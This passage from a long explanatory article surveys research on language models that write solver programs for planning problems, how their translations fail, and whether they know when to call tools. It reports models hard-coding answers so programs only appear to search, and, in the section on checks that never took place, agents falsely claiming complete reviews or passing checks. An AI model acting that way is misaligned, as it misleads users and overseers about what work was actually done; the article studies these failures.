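Some programs in *Reality Check* had no constraints. In one case, DeepSeek R1 worked out an itinerary in its reasoning and then wrote a Python program that just printed it, so the output looked like the result of a search even though the program hadn't done one.

A follow-up, *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, November 2026), measured how common this is. The study collected 2,000 programs from three open reasoning models, along with the reasoning trace the model wrote before each one. Another language model labelled each paragraph of the traces, and its labels matched a person's on 94% of a small sample.

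The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, but 85% of the traces did some of the solver's work by trying out values or ruling them out. This took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. Usually it was only wasted effort, because the program then searched for the answer again from scratch. But 9% of the programs that ran took over at least part of the trace's answer. In terms of the trip, they did it in these ways:

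- 47 programs were hard-coded, like one that prints "flight A, hotel Y" without computing anything.
- 88 were partly fixed, like one that sets the flight to A and searches only for a hotel.
- 28 were steered, like one that searches properly but tries A and Y first.

Steering did no harm in the few cases where the researchers could check it against a wrong answer. The hard-coded and partly fixed programs passed on the trace's errors. When the trace's answer was wrong, none of the 19 hard-coded programs and only 1 of the 13 partly fixed ones were correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that searched independently. Of those 84, 37 still printed the trace's wrong answer. A model that misreads a request while reasoning will probably write the misreading into its constraints too.

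Every hard-coded program passed the test when the trace's answer was right, so a success rate doesn't indicate whether a solver found the answer. This matters to a traveller because a program that prints a hard-coded answer can't establish that no cheaper trip exists, or that no trip is possible. The 9% figure may not carry over to other settings because GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of the 47 hard-coded programs, all for meeting problems in Python.

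Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the values worked far better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced names, times and durations with placeholders such as `Person1` and `T1`, and the program received the real values only when it ran. A model can't work out that a meeting fits at 14:00 if it doesn't know when anyone is busy. The number of tokens used for solving fell by 97%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, though the rise could be chance.

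Placeholders also keep the model from miscopying prices and times. But the researchers tested them on only two models and two datasets, where the values were easy to separate from the rest of the problem. A system working from a traveller's email would still have to pick out the values. Placeholders also don't prevent mistakes in the formulas, such as writing `rate` instead of `nights * rate`.

### Correct answers and trustworthy answers

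A program that often fails to give an answer may still be trustworthy when it gives one. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, May 2026) separates how often a program answers from how trustworthy its answers are. The benchmark has 100 problems, such as scheduling bus drivers or planning delivery routes, with 4,577 instances of different sizes. The scores cover the 2,565 instances that a reference solver could handle within 256 seconds.

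Three models wrote one program per problem, which then had to handle all of its instances. They did this in three ways: a search algorithm of their own in plain Python, constraints in Python for Google's OR-Tools solver, and constraints for the same solver in MiniZinc, a language designed for stating such problems. GPT-5.3-Codex's programs had these results, in percent:

| Way of writing the program | Instances solved correctly | Instances with an answer | Answers that were right |
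|---|---|---|---|
| Own search in Python | 63.4 | 78.1 | 81.2 |
| OR-Tools from Python | 70.2 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| OR-Tools from MiniZinc | 52.2 | 56.5 | 92.4 |

Programs that called OR-Tools from Python solved the most instances, but the answers that MiniZinc programs returned were more likely to be right. Both used the same solver, so the difference comes from the language. Models were probably trained on far more Python than MiniZinc, which would explain why they write Python more successfully. MiniZinc's checks reject some malformed programs before they return an answer.

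Whether MiniZinc or Python with OR-Tools is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 100 instances, the OR-Tools programs gave 18 more right answers than the MiniZinc programs and about four more wrong ones. If having no answer does no harm, MiniZinc is therefore preferable only when a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right one does good. If a separate verifier stops the wrong answers, Python with OR-Tools is better because it gives more right ones.

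The programs that did their own search were the least trustworthy, partly because some returned placeholder answers when they had no real solution. In a square-packing puzzle, GPT-5.3-Codex's program put every square in the same corner if there were more than 34. A chess program by DeepSeek-V3.2 fell back on a simple path with the comment "hope for the best".

Wang and colleagues then read the programs behind 750 of the wrong answers that the three models had produced with OR-Tools from Python. Every one came from a mistranslation:

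- In 38%, the program left out one or two constraints.
- In 36%, it recorded the answer in a different way from the benchmark. For example, all three models wrote an unmatched kidney donor as matched with themselves, which the checker rejected.
- In 16%, the model replaced the problem with a more familiar one. Asked to plan a shopping tour that could skip cities, two of the models required a visit to every city.
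- In 10%, it misread a special value, such as a fuel cost of 0, which meant that a route was free and not that it was closed.

The disagreements over notation arguably reflect a flaw in the benchmark, so the table probably understates the share of right answers. The omissions are more worrying because the solver's output gives no sign of them. They were rare in the *Reality Check* but common here, perhaps because these descriptions list four to ten constraints, sometimes spread over several paragraphs.

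### Why asking for speed introduced errors

Each model also wrote a second set of programs from a prompt that asked for efficiency as well as correctness. The median speed-up was at most 12%. GPT-5.3-Codex's overall results changed little, although the share of its answers that were correct fell slightly in all three languages. DeepSeek-V3.2's results worsened much more. With OR-Tools from Python, the share of its answers that were correct fell from 83.9% to 67.8%.

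A solver rules out an option only when the constraints prove that it can't work, but a model trying to speed up the search may rule out options because they look unpromising. For example, it might add a hard constraint that the traveller never set, such as a limit of 75 dollars a night for hotels. The solver would then have fewer trips to consider, but the limit would exclude the only workable one.

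GPT-5.3-Codex did something similar with the bus drivers. The task was to cover all trips with as few shifts as possible, and the input included a lower bound on the number of shifts. The program assumed that this bound was always achievable and looked only for schedules with exactly that many shifts. Most instances had no such schedule, and the success rate fell from 75% to 8%. In a number puzzle, the model replaced an exhaustive search of the small cases with a faster method that could get stuck, and the success rate fell from 83% to 9%.

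Later rounds of repair tended to keep these shortcuts, because the repair step checked only that the program ran and finished in time. Some shortcuts did help, mostly when the model used features built into the solver. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using the model to state the problem and testing any speed-up separately. A weekend trip hardly needs a speed-up, since the solver takes well under a second on a problem that small.

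### Testing the plan and the formal problem

Developers can guard against mistranslation by testing the result independently, restating the constraints to the user, translating the request twice, or restricting the formal language. Studies have measured how much independent tests and restricted languages increase the number of correct answers. The evidence for restating the constraints and translating twice is more limited or concerns something other than the number of correct answers.

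An independent test catches the missing hotel night if it recalculates the bill from the booking dates and the hotel's price list instead of copying the model's formula. A model can write such tests when no developer is available. In *CP-SynC*, Song and Cohen (2026) had models write three formal versions of each problem and, from the request alone, three sets of tests. If most of the tests rejected a version's answer, the model could repair that version or argue that the tests were wrong. In other calls, the model then compared the versions and the test results and voted for one version. On 100 problems, GPT-4o solved 78.0% this way, compared with 65.3% for the better of two earlier systems. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4 improved only from 84.3% to 86.3%.

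Most of the gain came from using several versions. With Qwen3-Next, a single version with repairs solved 69.0%, and three versions with a vote on the answer solved 78.0%. Adding the tests to that vote didn't help (77.7%), because the model sometimes changed correct programs to satisfy faulty tests. The tests helped only when the final vote weighed them against other evidence, which raised the score to 82.3%.

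Tests written by a model also miss errors when the tests and the formal problem share the same misreading of the request. *VeriSimpl* (2026) reports shared misreadings as the main reason its checks sometimes approved wrong answers. The formal problem and the model's own reasoning agreed because both misinterpreted the text in the same way.

Another kind of test changes the numbers in the request and checks whether the formal problem's result changes as it should. If the stay grows from two nights to three, the trip with hotel X should cost 110 dollars more. In the faulty version the price stays at 320 dollars, which reveals the error even if nobody knows the right answer. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) derives such tests that never flag a correct optimization model. A full set takes about 25 solver calls of a few milliseconds each.

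A formal problem that passes can still be wrong, though. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* reports that ReLoop, a system that also changes the numbers, raised Claude Opus's correctness from 22.6% to 31.1%, which still left more than two thirds of the answers wrong. In tests reported in *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), ReLoop raised very few false alarms but flagged only 9.5% of the cases where a program differed from the mathematical model it was supposed to implement.

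### Restating the constraints to the user

Only the traveller knows what they meant, so an application can restate the formal problem in ordinary language and ask them to confirm it, as VeriPlan does. The restatement has to include the details of the calculation, because the traveller would immediately notice the mistake in "Hotel X, 1 night, 110 dollars" but not in "total cost at most 400 dollars".

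The restatement also has to come from the formal problem alone. If the model sees the original request while it writes the restatement, it may copy "2 nights" from the request instead of taking the number from the formal problem. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), which translates requirements into a logic for statements about time, hides the request from the model at this stage. The user then confirms the restatement or corrects it, and the correction goes into the next attempt. The study used an automated stand-in for the user on its benchmarks and real people in a separate test.

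A stand-in for the user that has the right formula will detect every difference, but a person on a phone may tap "yes" without reading. The VeriPlan study didn't measure how many wrong rules its participants missed. People probably miss more of them when the list is long. An application could restate only the lines where an error would do the most harm, such as dates, the number of people and the total price.

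### Translating twice

Two translations of the same request should describe the same problem. An SMT solver can check whether they do by searching for a plan that one version allows and the other forbids. If one version charges for one night and the other for two, the solver would find flight A with hotel X, which only one version allows. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) produces the second version by translating the formula back into English and formalizing the English again. Each comparison took Z3 less than a second.

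This round trip can miss a formula that was wrong from the start. If the request was for two nights but the formula has one, the model restates the formula as "one night" and translates that back into a formula with one night, so the two formulas match. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), all 64 requirements for a medical device passed such a check. This suggests that the model translates consistently, but it doesn't show that the check would have caught a wrong formula. Comparing the restated text with the original request can help, if the comparison is sensitive enough to tell "one night" from "two nights".

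Translating the request twice, separately, avoids this problem, but both translations can still contain the same mistake. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, all three models failed several of the same problems, even though they came from different companies. Two translations can also disagree without either being wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that a sentence may have no single correct formal meaning. If one translation treats "around 400 dollars" as a strict limit and the other allows 410, the application should ask the traveller.

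In the largest test of agreement between mathematical models and programs, the two often matched even when the answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues used SMT solvers to compare them in 18,204 outputs from older Qwen models, each of which was supposed to contain both. Their system then repaired or rebuilt whichever part was missing or different. The share of outputs in which the two parts matched rose from 43.2% to 88.2%, but the share with a correct answer rose only from 27.1% to 40.2%.

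The share of matching pairs that gave a correct answer fell from 58% before the repairs to 46% afterwards. The system had created many of the new matches by generating one version from the other, so the two had to match, and any mistake in the original appeared in both. A match is evidence of a correct translation only if the two versions are independent.

### Restricting the language

A model writing general solver code makes many decisions that the request says nothing about, such as which variables to create and how to link them. A restricted language takes most of those decisions away. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, designed one for scheduling with only seven kinds of statement. A two-step job in a workshop could look like this:

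```
task("sand", machine="bench", duration=3)
task("paint", machine="booth", duration=2)
before("sand", "paint")
```

An ordinary deterministic program translates these lines into code for OR-Tools. The model never writes the inequality that makes painting start after sanding ends, so it can't get it backwards. It can still name the wrong machine or leave out a task.

On 300 scheduling problems, Qwen3.5-27B produced a valid schedule for 23.7% when it wrote the schedule directly, 21.7% when it wrote solver code, and 55.3% when it used the restricted language. For the smaller Devstral Small 2, the figures were 1.3%, 7.0% and 28.3%. A separate program checked every schedule against the original problem, so these percentages count only correct schedules.

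Much of the improvement, however, came from more programs running. With solver code, 62.7% of Qwen's attempts failed outright, compared with 16.0% in the restricted language. Among the remaining attempts, the share with a valid schedule rose only from about 58% to 66%, so the restricted language prevented more coding errors than mistranslations.

Sharma and Sharma didn't test the language with the strongest models, which have less to gain from help with coding. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 56.7% with ordinary solver code, up from 4.7% when it wrote schedules directly. GPT-5.5 did slightly better writing schedules directly (57.0%) than with solver code (53.3%).

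Like a fixed formal model, a restricted language suits applications that handle many similar requests. A travel company could define a hotel stay by its arrival date, departure date and nightly rate, and have ordinary code count the nights and multiply by the rate. The language model could then no longer leave out the multiplication, but it could still enter the wrong departure date.

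## Whether models recognize when they need help

Many applications let the model decide whether to call a solver, and it can make the wrong choice for several reasons. With the trip request, the model could miss the museum's 14:00 start, notice the start time but overrate its own plan, or answer without the solver despite having good reason to doubt the plan.

These failures need different remedies. A checklist helps a model that overlooks constraints. A model that overrates its plans needs better information about its past results, and one that doesn't seek help even when its confidence is low needs software that decides when to send a plan to a verifier or solver.

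### Noticing the constraints

A plan that breaks a constraint doesn't show whether the model overlooked the constraint or tried and failed to meet it. Stated constraints seem to be the smaller problem, since GPT-5.6 failed the TREK tests mainly on needs the traveller only implied.

Solver programs give more direct evidence because their constraints are visible. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, many of the faulty programs omitted constraints stated in the problem descriptions. A model that has dropped a constraint has no basis for flagging a plan that breaks it, so good judgement about its own reliability wouldn't help.

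### When a model needs a tool

Earlier studies of tool use mostly had people or a strong model label which questions needed a tool. But the same arithmetic problem can be easy for one model and too hard for another. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines tool necessity separately for each model. A model attempts each problem ten times without tools, and it counts as needing a tool for that problem if any attempt fails.

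More attempts make the test stricter. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of ten correct answers in a row, so it usually fails the test. One that solves it 80% of the time still has an 11% chance of passing. Averaged over four models, the share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a tool rose from 26.2% with five attempts to 34.7% with fifteen. Ten attempts can't establish the 95% or 99.95% reliability that the cost rule may require before a model plans alone.

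The definition also leaves out whether the tool would help. A request can need a solver in this sense and still get a worse answer with one if the model formalizes the request badly.

### Calls that don't match the need

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared when models needed a calculator with when they called it, using 4,000 arithmetic problems. The mismatch rate in the table includes both missing and unnecessary calls, and the other percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

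| Model | Problems that needed the calculator | Called it when needed | Called it when not needed | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |

Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator more often on problems it could reliably solve on its own than on those it couldn't. The other three models called it somewhat more often when they needed it.

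The mismatch rate counts unnecessary and missing calls equally, and by that measure Qwen3-4B is the best of the four models. Qwen3-4B left out 581 calls that it needed, while Qwen3-8B left out only 140 but made 1,526 unnecessary ones. If a wrong answer is much worse than an unnecessary call, Qwen3-8B's behavior is preferable.

Whether a model overuses or underuses a tool can also change with the subject. On 817 factual questions with a search tool, the mismatch rates were 30.8% to 41.8%, and Qwen3-8B now skipped necessary calls more often than it made unnecessary ones. A developer who has seen a model overuse a calculator can't assume that it will overuse a solver.

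In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute both neglect and overuse of tools to models misjudging their own competence, saying that overconfident models use tools too little and underconfident ones too much. Cheng and colleagues think that models often judge their competence correctly but fail to act on that judgement. If they are right, teaching a model about its limits won't be enough to correct its tool use.

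### Reading need from hidden states

Their evidence comes from inside the models. As a model processes a request, each of its layers represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small program that tries to predict something from those numbers. For tool necessity, it calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for problems that needed a tool and low for the rest. Cheng and colleagues trained their probes on 70% of the problems and tested them on the others.

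For most of the models, the probes predicted need fairly well on arithmetic and less well on factual questions, whose wording gives fewer clues to their difficulty. A second set of probes predicted whether the model would call the tool.

For each problem, Cheng and colleagues then compared whether the model actually needed help, what the probe predicted, and what the model chose to do. In most of the mismatches, the probe was right about the need but the model did the opposite, often even when the probe was very confident. They call this a "knowing-doing gap".

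They also used the probe to control tool calls, forcing a call when it predicted that the model needed the tool and blocking the call otherwise. The table gives the mismatch rates on the test problems, in percent. The last column, calculated from the full datasets, gives the rate if the model never called the tool.

| Model and task | Model decides | Probe decides | No calls at all |
|---|---|---|---|
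| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 30.5 | 19.9 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8 | 14.8 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 28.7 | 15.9 | 27.9 |

The probe beat the models' own decisions in all four cases. In three of them, never calling the tool also beat the models' decisions, even though that rule gives no help on the problems that need it. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over never calling the tool is much smaller than its advantage over the model.

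Before solving each problem, the models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether they needed a tool. Their answers predicted need poorly, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every factual question. Asking also changed whether the models called the calculator in 18% to 49% of arithmetic cases, so developers can't treat the question as a neutral measurement.

### Discouraging calls and steering them

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, reach a similar conclusion with a broader benchmark, When2Tool. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools and with easy, medium and hard tasks. They cover three reasons for needing a tool:

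- The calculation is too large, as when multiplying numbers in the billions.
- The model can't know the fact, such as the year of an invented treaty.
- The procedure has too many steps to follow reliably, as when tracing a program through 20 rounds of a loop.

The study tested six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Without tools, they solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks and 15.5% of the hard ones. When the models had tools, they used them far too often. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

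Telling the model that tools are expensive and that it should use them sparingly reduced the number of calls, but it also removed calls the model needed. The table shows the average change from an ordinary prompt, with accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, all tasks | Calls per task, all tasks | Accuracy, hard tasks | Calls per task, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −1.0 | −0.06 | −1.9 | −0.04 |
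| "Use sparingly" | −8.4 | −0.46 | −11.1 | −0.35 |
| "Use sparingly", after reasoning about need | −19.7 | −1.00 | −29.3 | −0.84 |
| Steering by a probe | −1.7 | −0.48 | −0.8 | −0.24 |

Reasoning first about whether they needed a tool badly hurt the Llama models' performance. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, even without any instruction to save calls. The model wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call, so it failed to act on a need it had recognized.

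The probe in the last row was trained on 900 tasks, each labelled by whether the model had solved it without tools. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen task that needed a tool higher than a randomly chosen task that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Sun and colleagues have software write the first sentence of the model's reply, saying either that the model can manage alone or that it needs a tool. The model writes the rest and can still choose differently. This reduced tool calls by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Changing the score at which the probe recommends a tool trades accuracy against the number of calls.

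The average combines very different results, including a 5.2-point gain for Llama-3.3-70B and a 9.8-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B. The smaller model often ignored the opening sentence. When the software forced the format of a tool call instead, it regained much of its accuracy at the settings that allowed more calls.

### Finding a free slot

One When2Tool environment comes close to planning. The easy tasks have two or three meetings, and the model must say whether a free hour exists. The medium tasks have six to ten, and the model must find every free half hour. The hard tasks have 15 or more, and the model must find the first free hour, or one that meets further constraints. The model can call a function that takes the meetings and the required duration and returns the free slots.

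These tasks have hard constraints, since a slot that overlaps a meeting by one minute is wrong. The choice of whether to get help also resembles one an office assistant would face many times a day.

The calendar tasks are much simpler than planning a trip. A program can sort the meetings by starting time and find the gaps in one pass, without making choices that affect later ones. The function accepts a plain list of meetings, so the model has nothing to formalize. The number of meetings in the request is a good clue to the difficulty, whereas in a travel request, one extra sentence such as "we must be home by six" can make an easy trip impossible without making the text look harder. The benchmark's headline results pool the calendar tasks with the rest, so they don't show how well a probe works on scheduling.

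### Do the models "already know"?

The title of the When2Tool paper claims that models recognize when they need help. A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information related to need, but that information may only describe the request. For example, a hidden state encodes how long a number is, and longer numbers are harder to multiply, so a probe could predict need from length alone. Similarly, some of When2Tool's hard tasks mention things like "Taskforce Nimbus-73", whose names alone suggest that no model has seen them.

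The same problem affects the argument that most errors lie between recognition and action. Cheng and colleagues use the probe's output to measure what the model recognizes, but the probe was trained on the correct labels. A program that only counted digits might also predict when a model needs help better than the model's calls do. If so, their tracing method would attribute most errors to the step from recognition to action, even if the model had never assessed its own ability.

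Cheng and colleagues' strongest causal evidence concerns the other probes, which predict calls. Pushing the hidden states in the direction that those probes associate with calling or not calling corrected 66% to 100% of the wrong choices, so the probes detect something that influences behaviour. They acknowledge that their evidence on recognition is only correlational, because no output directly shows what a model believes about its need.

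Sun and colleagues tried to separate need from difficulty. Using Qwen3-4B, they trained a second probe only to tell the benchmark's easy tasks from its hard ones, with no information about which tasks the model had failed. They also tested a system that asked the model whether it could do without tools. At similar numbers of calls, the results were:

| Basis for the decision | Accuracy | Calls per task |
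|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 81.4% | 0.50 |
| Probe trained on difficulty | 82.2% | 0.47 |
| Probe trained on the model's own failures | 84.8% | 0.46 |

Knowing which tasks this model failed therefore added about 2.6 points here, and perhaps less, because the difficulty probe had fewer training examples and none of medium difficulty. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that their probe is independent of surface difficulty.

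The probe's results on new tasks support the same conclusion. When it was applied without retraining to six sets of search questions, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80. The probe is still useful in that range, but a model with a general sense of its own limits should probably produce a more consistent signal.

The phrase "already know" is therefore too strong. The hidden states contain a usable warning, but the models studied use it poorly. A developer can use the warning without settling what the model knows, but only with access to the hidden states. Companies usually don't offer that access to customers of their commercial models.

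The probe also needs labels. For planning, this means running the model on many sample requests and using a verifier to determine which plans are valid. If that verifier is also available when real requests arrive, checking the finished plan is more reliable than predicting whether it will fail. The probe adds less than a millisecond, so it could still save time by sending hard requests to a solver before the model writes a plan.

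### Telling a model its weaknesses

If a model only lacks knowledge of its own record, showing it that record should help. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 16 models and 597 tasks. Each task combined two of eight skills, such as arithmetic and reasoning about time. Earlier tests had identified each model's weaker skills. The main measure was how often a model went ahead alone on a part that required a weak skill and got it wrong.

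This happened 60.0% of the time when the models had no information and 60.5% when they saw their own scores. Adding an instruction about how to use the scores lowered the rate to 51.4%. The rate fell to 14.3% when a separate program used the scores to force the models to hand over parts requiring weak skills.

The last drop is less impressive than it looks because handing over a part never counts as a failure. A rule that forces a model to ask for help therefore lowers the rate almost automatically, even if the help is bad. Wang also estimated overall success with a helper that was right only about half the time. In that estimate, the program raised success from 37.3% to 47.5%, which is a better guide to its value. About 39% of the handovers were unnecessary.

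The comparison between the first two figures doesn't have this weakness, since the models could choose in both cases. It suggests that adding a line such as "you make mistakes in 40% of budgets" to the prompt would have little effect by itself.

*MIRROR* also shows why judging a whole plan may be harder than judging its parts. On 112 tasks that combined two skills, every model had average confidence above 73% but accuracy below 54%. The increase in confidence error over single-skill tasks was among the largest for tasks combining space and time, as delivery routes do. It was among the smallest for tasks combining arithmetic and time, which are the closest to planning a trip with a budget and a timetable.

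### Writing code without delegating

A model that can call a tool may still do the work itself. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2024) studied OpenAI models that could run code. GPT-4o multiplied small numbers correctly in text and wrote code for very large ones. For numbers in between, it often worked in text and got the answer wrong. The weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini switched to code earlier and made no mistakes.

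In the Game of 24, GPT-4o never used code, and both weaker models beat it. GPT-4o-mini did write code, but some of it only evaluated a formula that the model had already guessed. A program that tried every combination of the numbers would have found the answer. When instructed to use code, the models wrote more programs that only evaluated a guess, and they did no better than with text.

These models are now old, but hard-coded solver programs were still appearing in November 2026, as the previous section described. Counting calls to a solver may therefore overestimate how much work the solver does. An application can check whether the program contains the user's constraints, or change the budget and see whether the answer changes.

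### Frontier models and full plans

None of these experiments measures whether a leading model of late 2026 calls a planning solver when it needs one. The probe studies used small and mid-sized open models on mostly short tasks, although Cheng and colleagues found similar signals in a 70-billion-parameter model. The only leading commercial model in *MIRROR* was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attempted and failed 93.7% of the parts that required its weak skills. In the July 2026 survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues conclude that models predict their own success better than chance but don't reliably change their strategy in response. They describe research on tool-use decisions as limited.

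The DeepPlanning results come closest to filling this gap. Claude Opus 4.5 skipped more travel-time lookups when a trip had more stops, underusing the tool on full planning requests when it needed it most. But a lookup only supplies a fact, so the result doesn't show how the model would use a solver.

Researchers could apply the ten-attempt definition to travel requests, using a benchmark's grading code to check the plans. On the hardest requests, a model would almost always need help. GPT-5.2 got 35.0% of its DeepPlanning trips right, so it would produce ten valid plans in a row for few of them. A model's ability to recognize when it needs help would matter more in a mix of requests, where some involve two meetings and others a week in four cities.

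### Checks that never took place

Users may also rely on what the model says it has checked. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared such statements with records of what the agents did in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five review tasks, including one that involved turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief. All the files fit in the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

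The agents left at least one file unreviewed in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading because it claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 had the best coverage, with 47 complete reviews in 100 runs, but 40 of its other 53 reports were misleading. GPT-5.6-Sol's reports were misleading in 56 of its 59 incomplete runs.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had covered everything. The study doesn't report how often models falsely claim to have checked a budget, which is a much shorter job than reading a folder of files. Still, a statement like "I confirmed all the opening times" is weak evidence that the model looked them up.

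Running a check doesn't guarantee an honest report of its result either. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) counted between 17 and 55 confirmed false claims of completion per model. In some, the agent reported that all checks had passed although its own numbers were below the required level. A travel-planning agent that did this would calculate a cost of $430 and tell the user that the trip fits a $400 budget.

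Smyth and colleagues found the gaps by comparing each report with the log of tool calls. An application can make the same comparison and display "opening times checked" only if the log contains the lookups and a verifier has accepted the plan. The verifier should send its verdict directly to the user so that the model can't misreport it.

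## Whether models can be trained to delegate

Probes and forced calls work around a model that decides badly when to get help. Training might improve the decision itself, but "training a model to use tools" can mean several things. For the 400-dollar trip, a developer could train a model to

- write a valid itinerary without help,
- describe the trip correctly to a solver,
- choose between planning alone and calling the solver, or
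- predict how likely its own itinerary is to be valid.

A model can learn any one of these skills without the others. For example, a model that writes perfect solver code may still call the solver for a trip with only two options. A model may also predict its failures accurately but still try to solve problems it expects to get wrong.

Most of the studies use supervised training, reinforcement learning, or both. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it makes several attempts at a problem, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

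### Planning without help

A validator such as VAL can supply the reward, so a model can practise on problems nobody has written a plan for. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (January 2026). They generated 40,000 problems from ten competition domains and used a classical planner to write a plan for each. After three rounds of imitating these plans, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from the same domains.

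For the version with VAL, they began with one round of imitation, because the original model wrote so few valid plans that it would have earned almost no reward. The model then wrote three plans per problem, and VAL's verdict set the reward:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The plan is legal and reaches the goal | 1 |
| The plan is legal but misses the goal | 0.1 |
| An action's preconditions don't hold | −0.1 |
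| VAL can't read the plan, or it fails in another way | 0 |

This model reached 78.1%, while three rounds of imitation in the same plan format reached only 72.2%, so the reward helped. Imitation had scored higher with a longer format, which turned out to be easier to learn. The reward's effect varied by domain. Compared with imitation in the shorter format, success rose from 4% to 92% in Blocksworld but fell from 62% to 14% in a parking domain.

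Belcamino and colleagues also gave every version of the model 500 problems from two domains it had never seen, and none of the versions solved any. Most plans used legal actions but went in circles or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The versions that learned only by imitation did the same, so the reward of 0.1 for legal plans that go nowhere is probably not the cause.

Belcamino and colleagues tested only a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on ten domains, and they don't claim that training can never generalize. Gemini 3.1 Pro plans far better in domains that look unfamiliar, such as those with random names. Still, a travel company that trained a small model on hotel bookings this way shouldn't expect it to handle staff rotas.

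Within one domain, training can work with very few examples. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, had Qwen3-14B reason at length about Blocksworld problems in which something had changed partway through a plan. VAL accepted 24 of the resulting plans, and Salas trained the same model on them to produce such plans without the long reasoning. On 80 new problems, the model solved 1 without reasoning before training and 57 after, while the untrained model solved 30 with reasoning. Eight repetitions of the training each gave between 45 and 70 successes.

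The trained model was more reliable than the reasoning version and used about one eighty-sixth as many tokens. But all the problems had five or six blocks, and the study didn't test whether what the model learned carries over to another domain.

Salas also checked whether VAL was needed to choose the training plans. In a first comparison, training on plans chosen by VAL gave much better results than training on plans the model chose itself, but the advantage didn't persist over eight repetitions. A few bad examples may do little harm in training, but even one bad plan does harm if it reaches a traveller.

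### Describing a problem to a solver

In October 2026, Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, trained models to write and run solver programs for logic puzzles. The training has three stages:

1. **Synthetic problems.** Templates generate 16 kinds of problem, such as graph colouring and Sudoku. Each comes in three forms, which ask whether a solution exists, what it is, or how many there are. Every template includes a correct solver program, so running the program gives the answer or a way to check one.
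2. **Supervised warm-up.** The model imitates 1,260 of these examples and learns how to call the solvers.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practises on 1,575 puzzles from a benchmark called SAT-Bench, which ask whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Each prompt names one of five solvers at random and requires the model to use it.

The reward in the last stage is the sum of four parts. A readable answer earns 0.1, and so does a final program that runs and uses the named solver. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses slightly more than 1. The model earns another point if its formula is equivalent to the true one.

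Z3 can check a formula for equivalence only against a known correct formula. SAT-Bench has one for each puzzle because its puzzles were made from formulas, but a traveller's email doesn't come with one.

As a result, a model that gets the right answer from a wrong formula earns 1.2 points, the same as one that writes the right formula and then says "I don't know". A model has to get both the formula and the answer right to earn the full 2.2.

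The penalty for wrong answers is there to discourage guessing. If a wrong answer scores −1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number, a coin flip on a yes-or-no question scores on average

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1 − ε) = −ε/2,

which is slightly worse than the 0 for "I don't know". But the penalty discourages little more than blind guessing. A model that is 55% sure still gains by answering, as long as ε is small. In general, if a wrong answer costs λ points, answering pays when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). For a model that should answer only when it is at least 95% sure, λ would have to be 19.

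The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. Enigmata is a collection of puzzles that the models didn't train on. ReTool is a simpler kind of reinforcement learning that lets the model run code but doesn't reward it for using a solver or for writing the right formula.

| Model | SAT-Bench | Enigmata |
|---|---|---|
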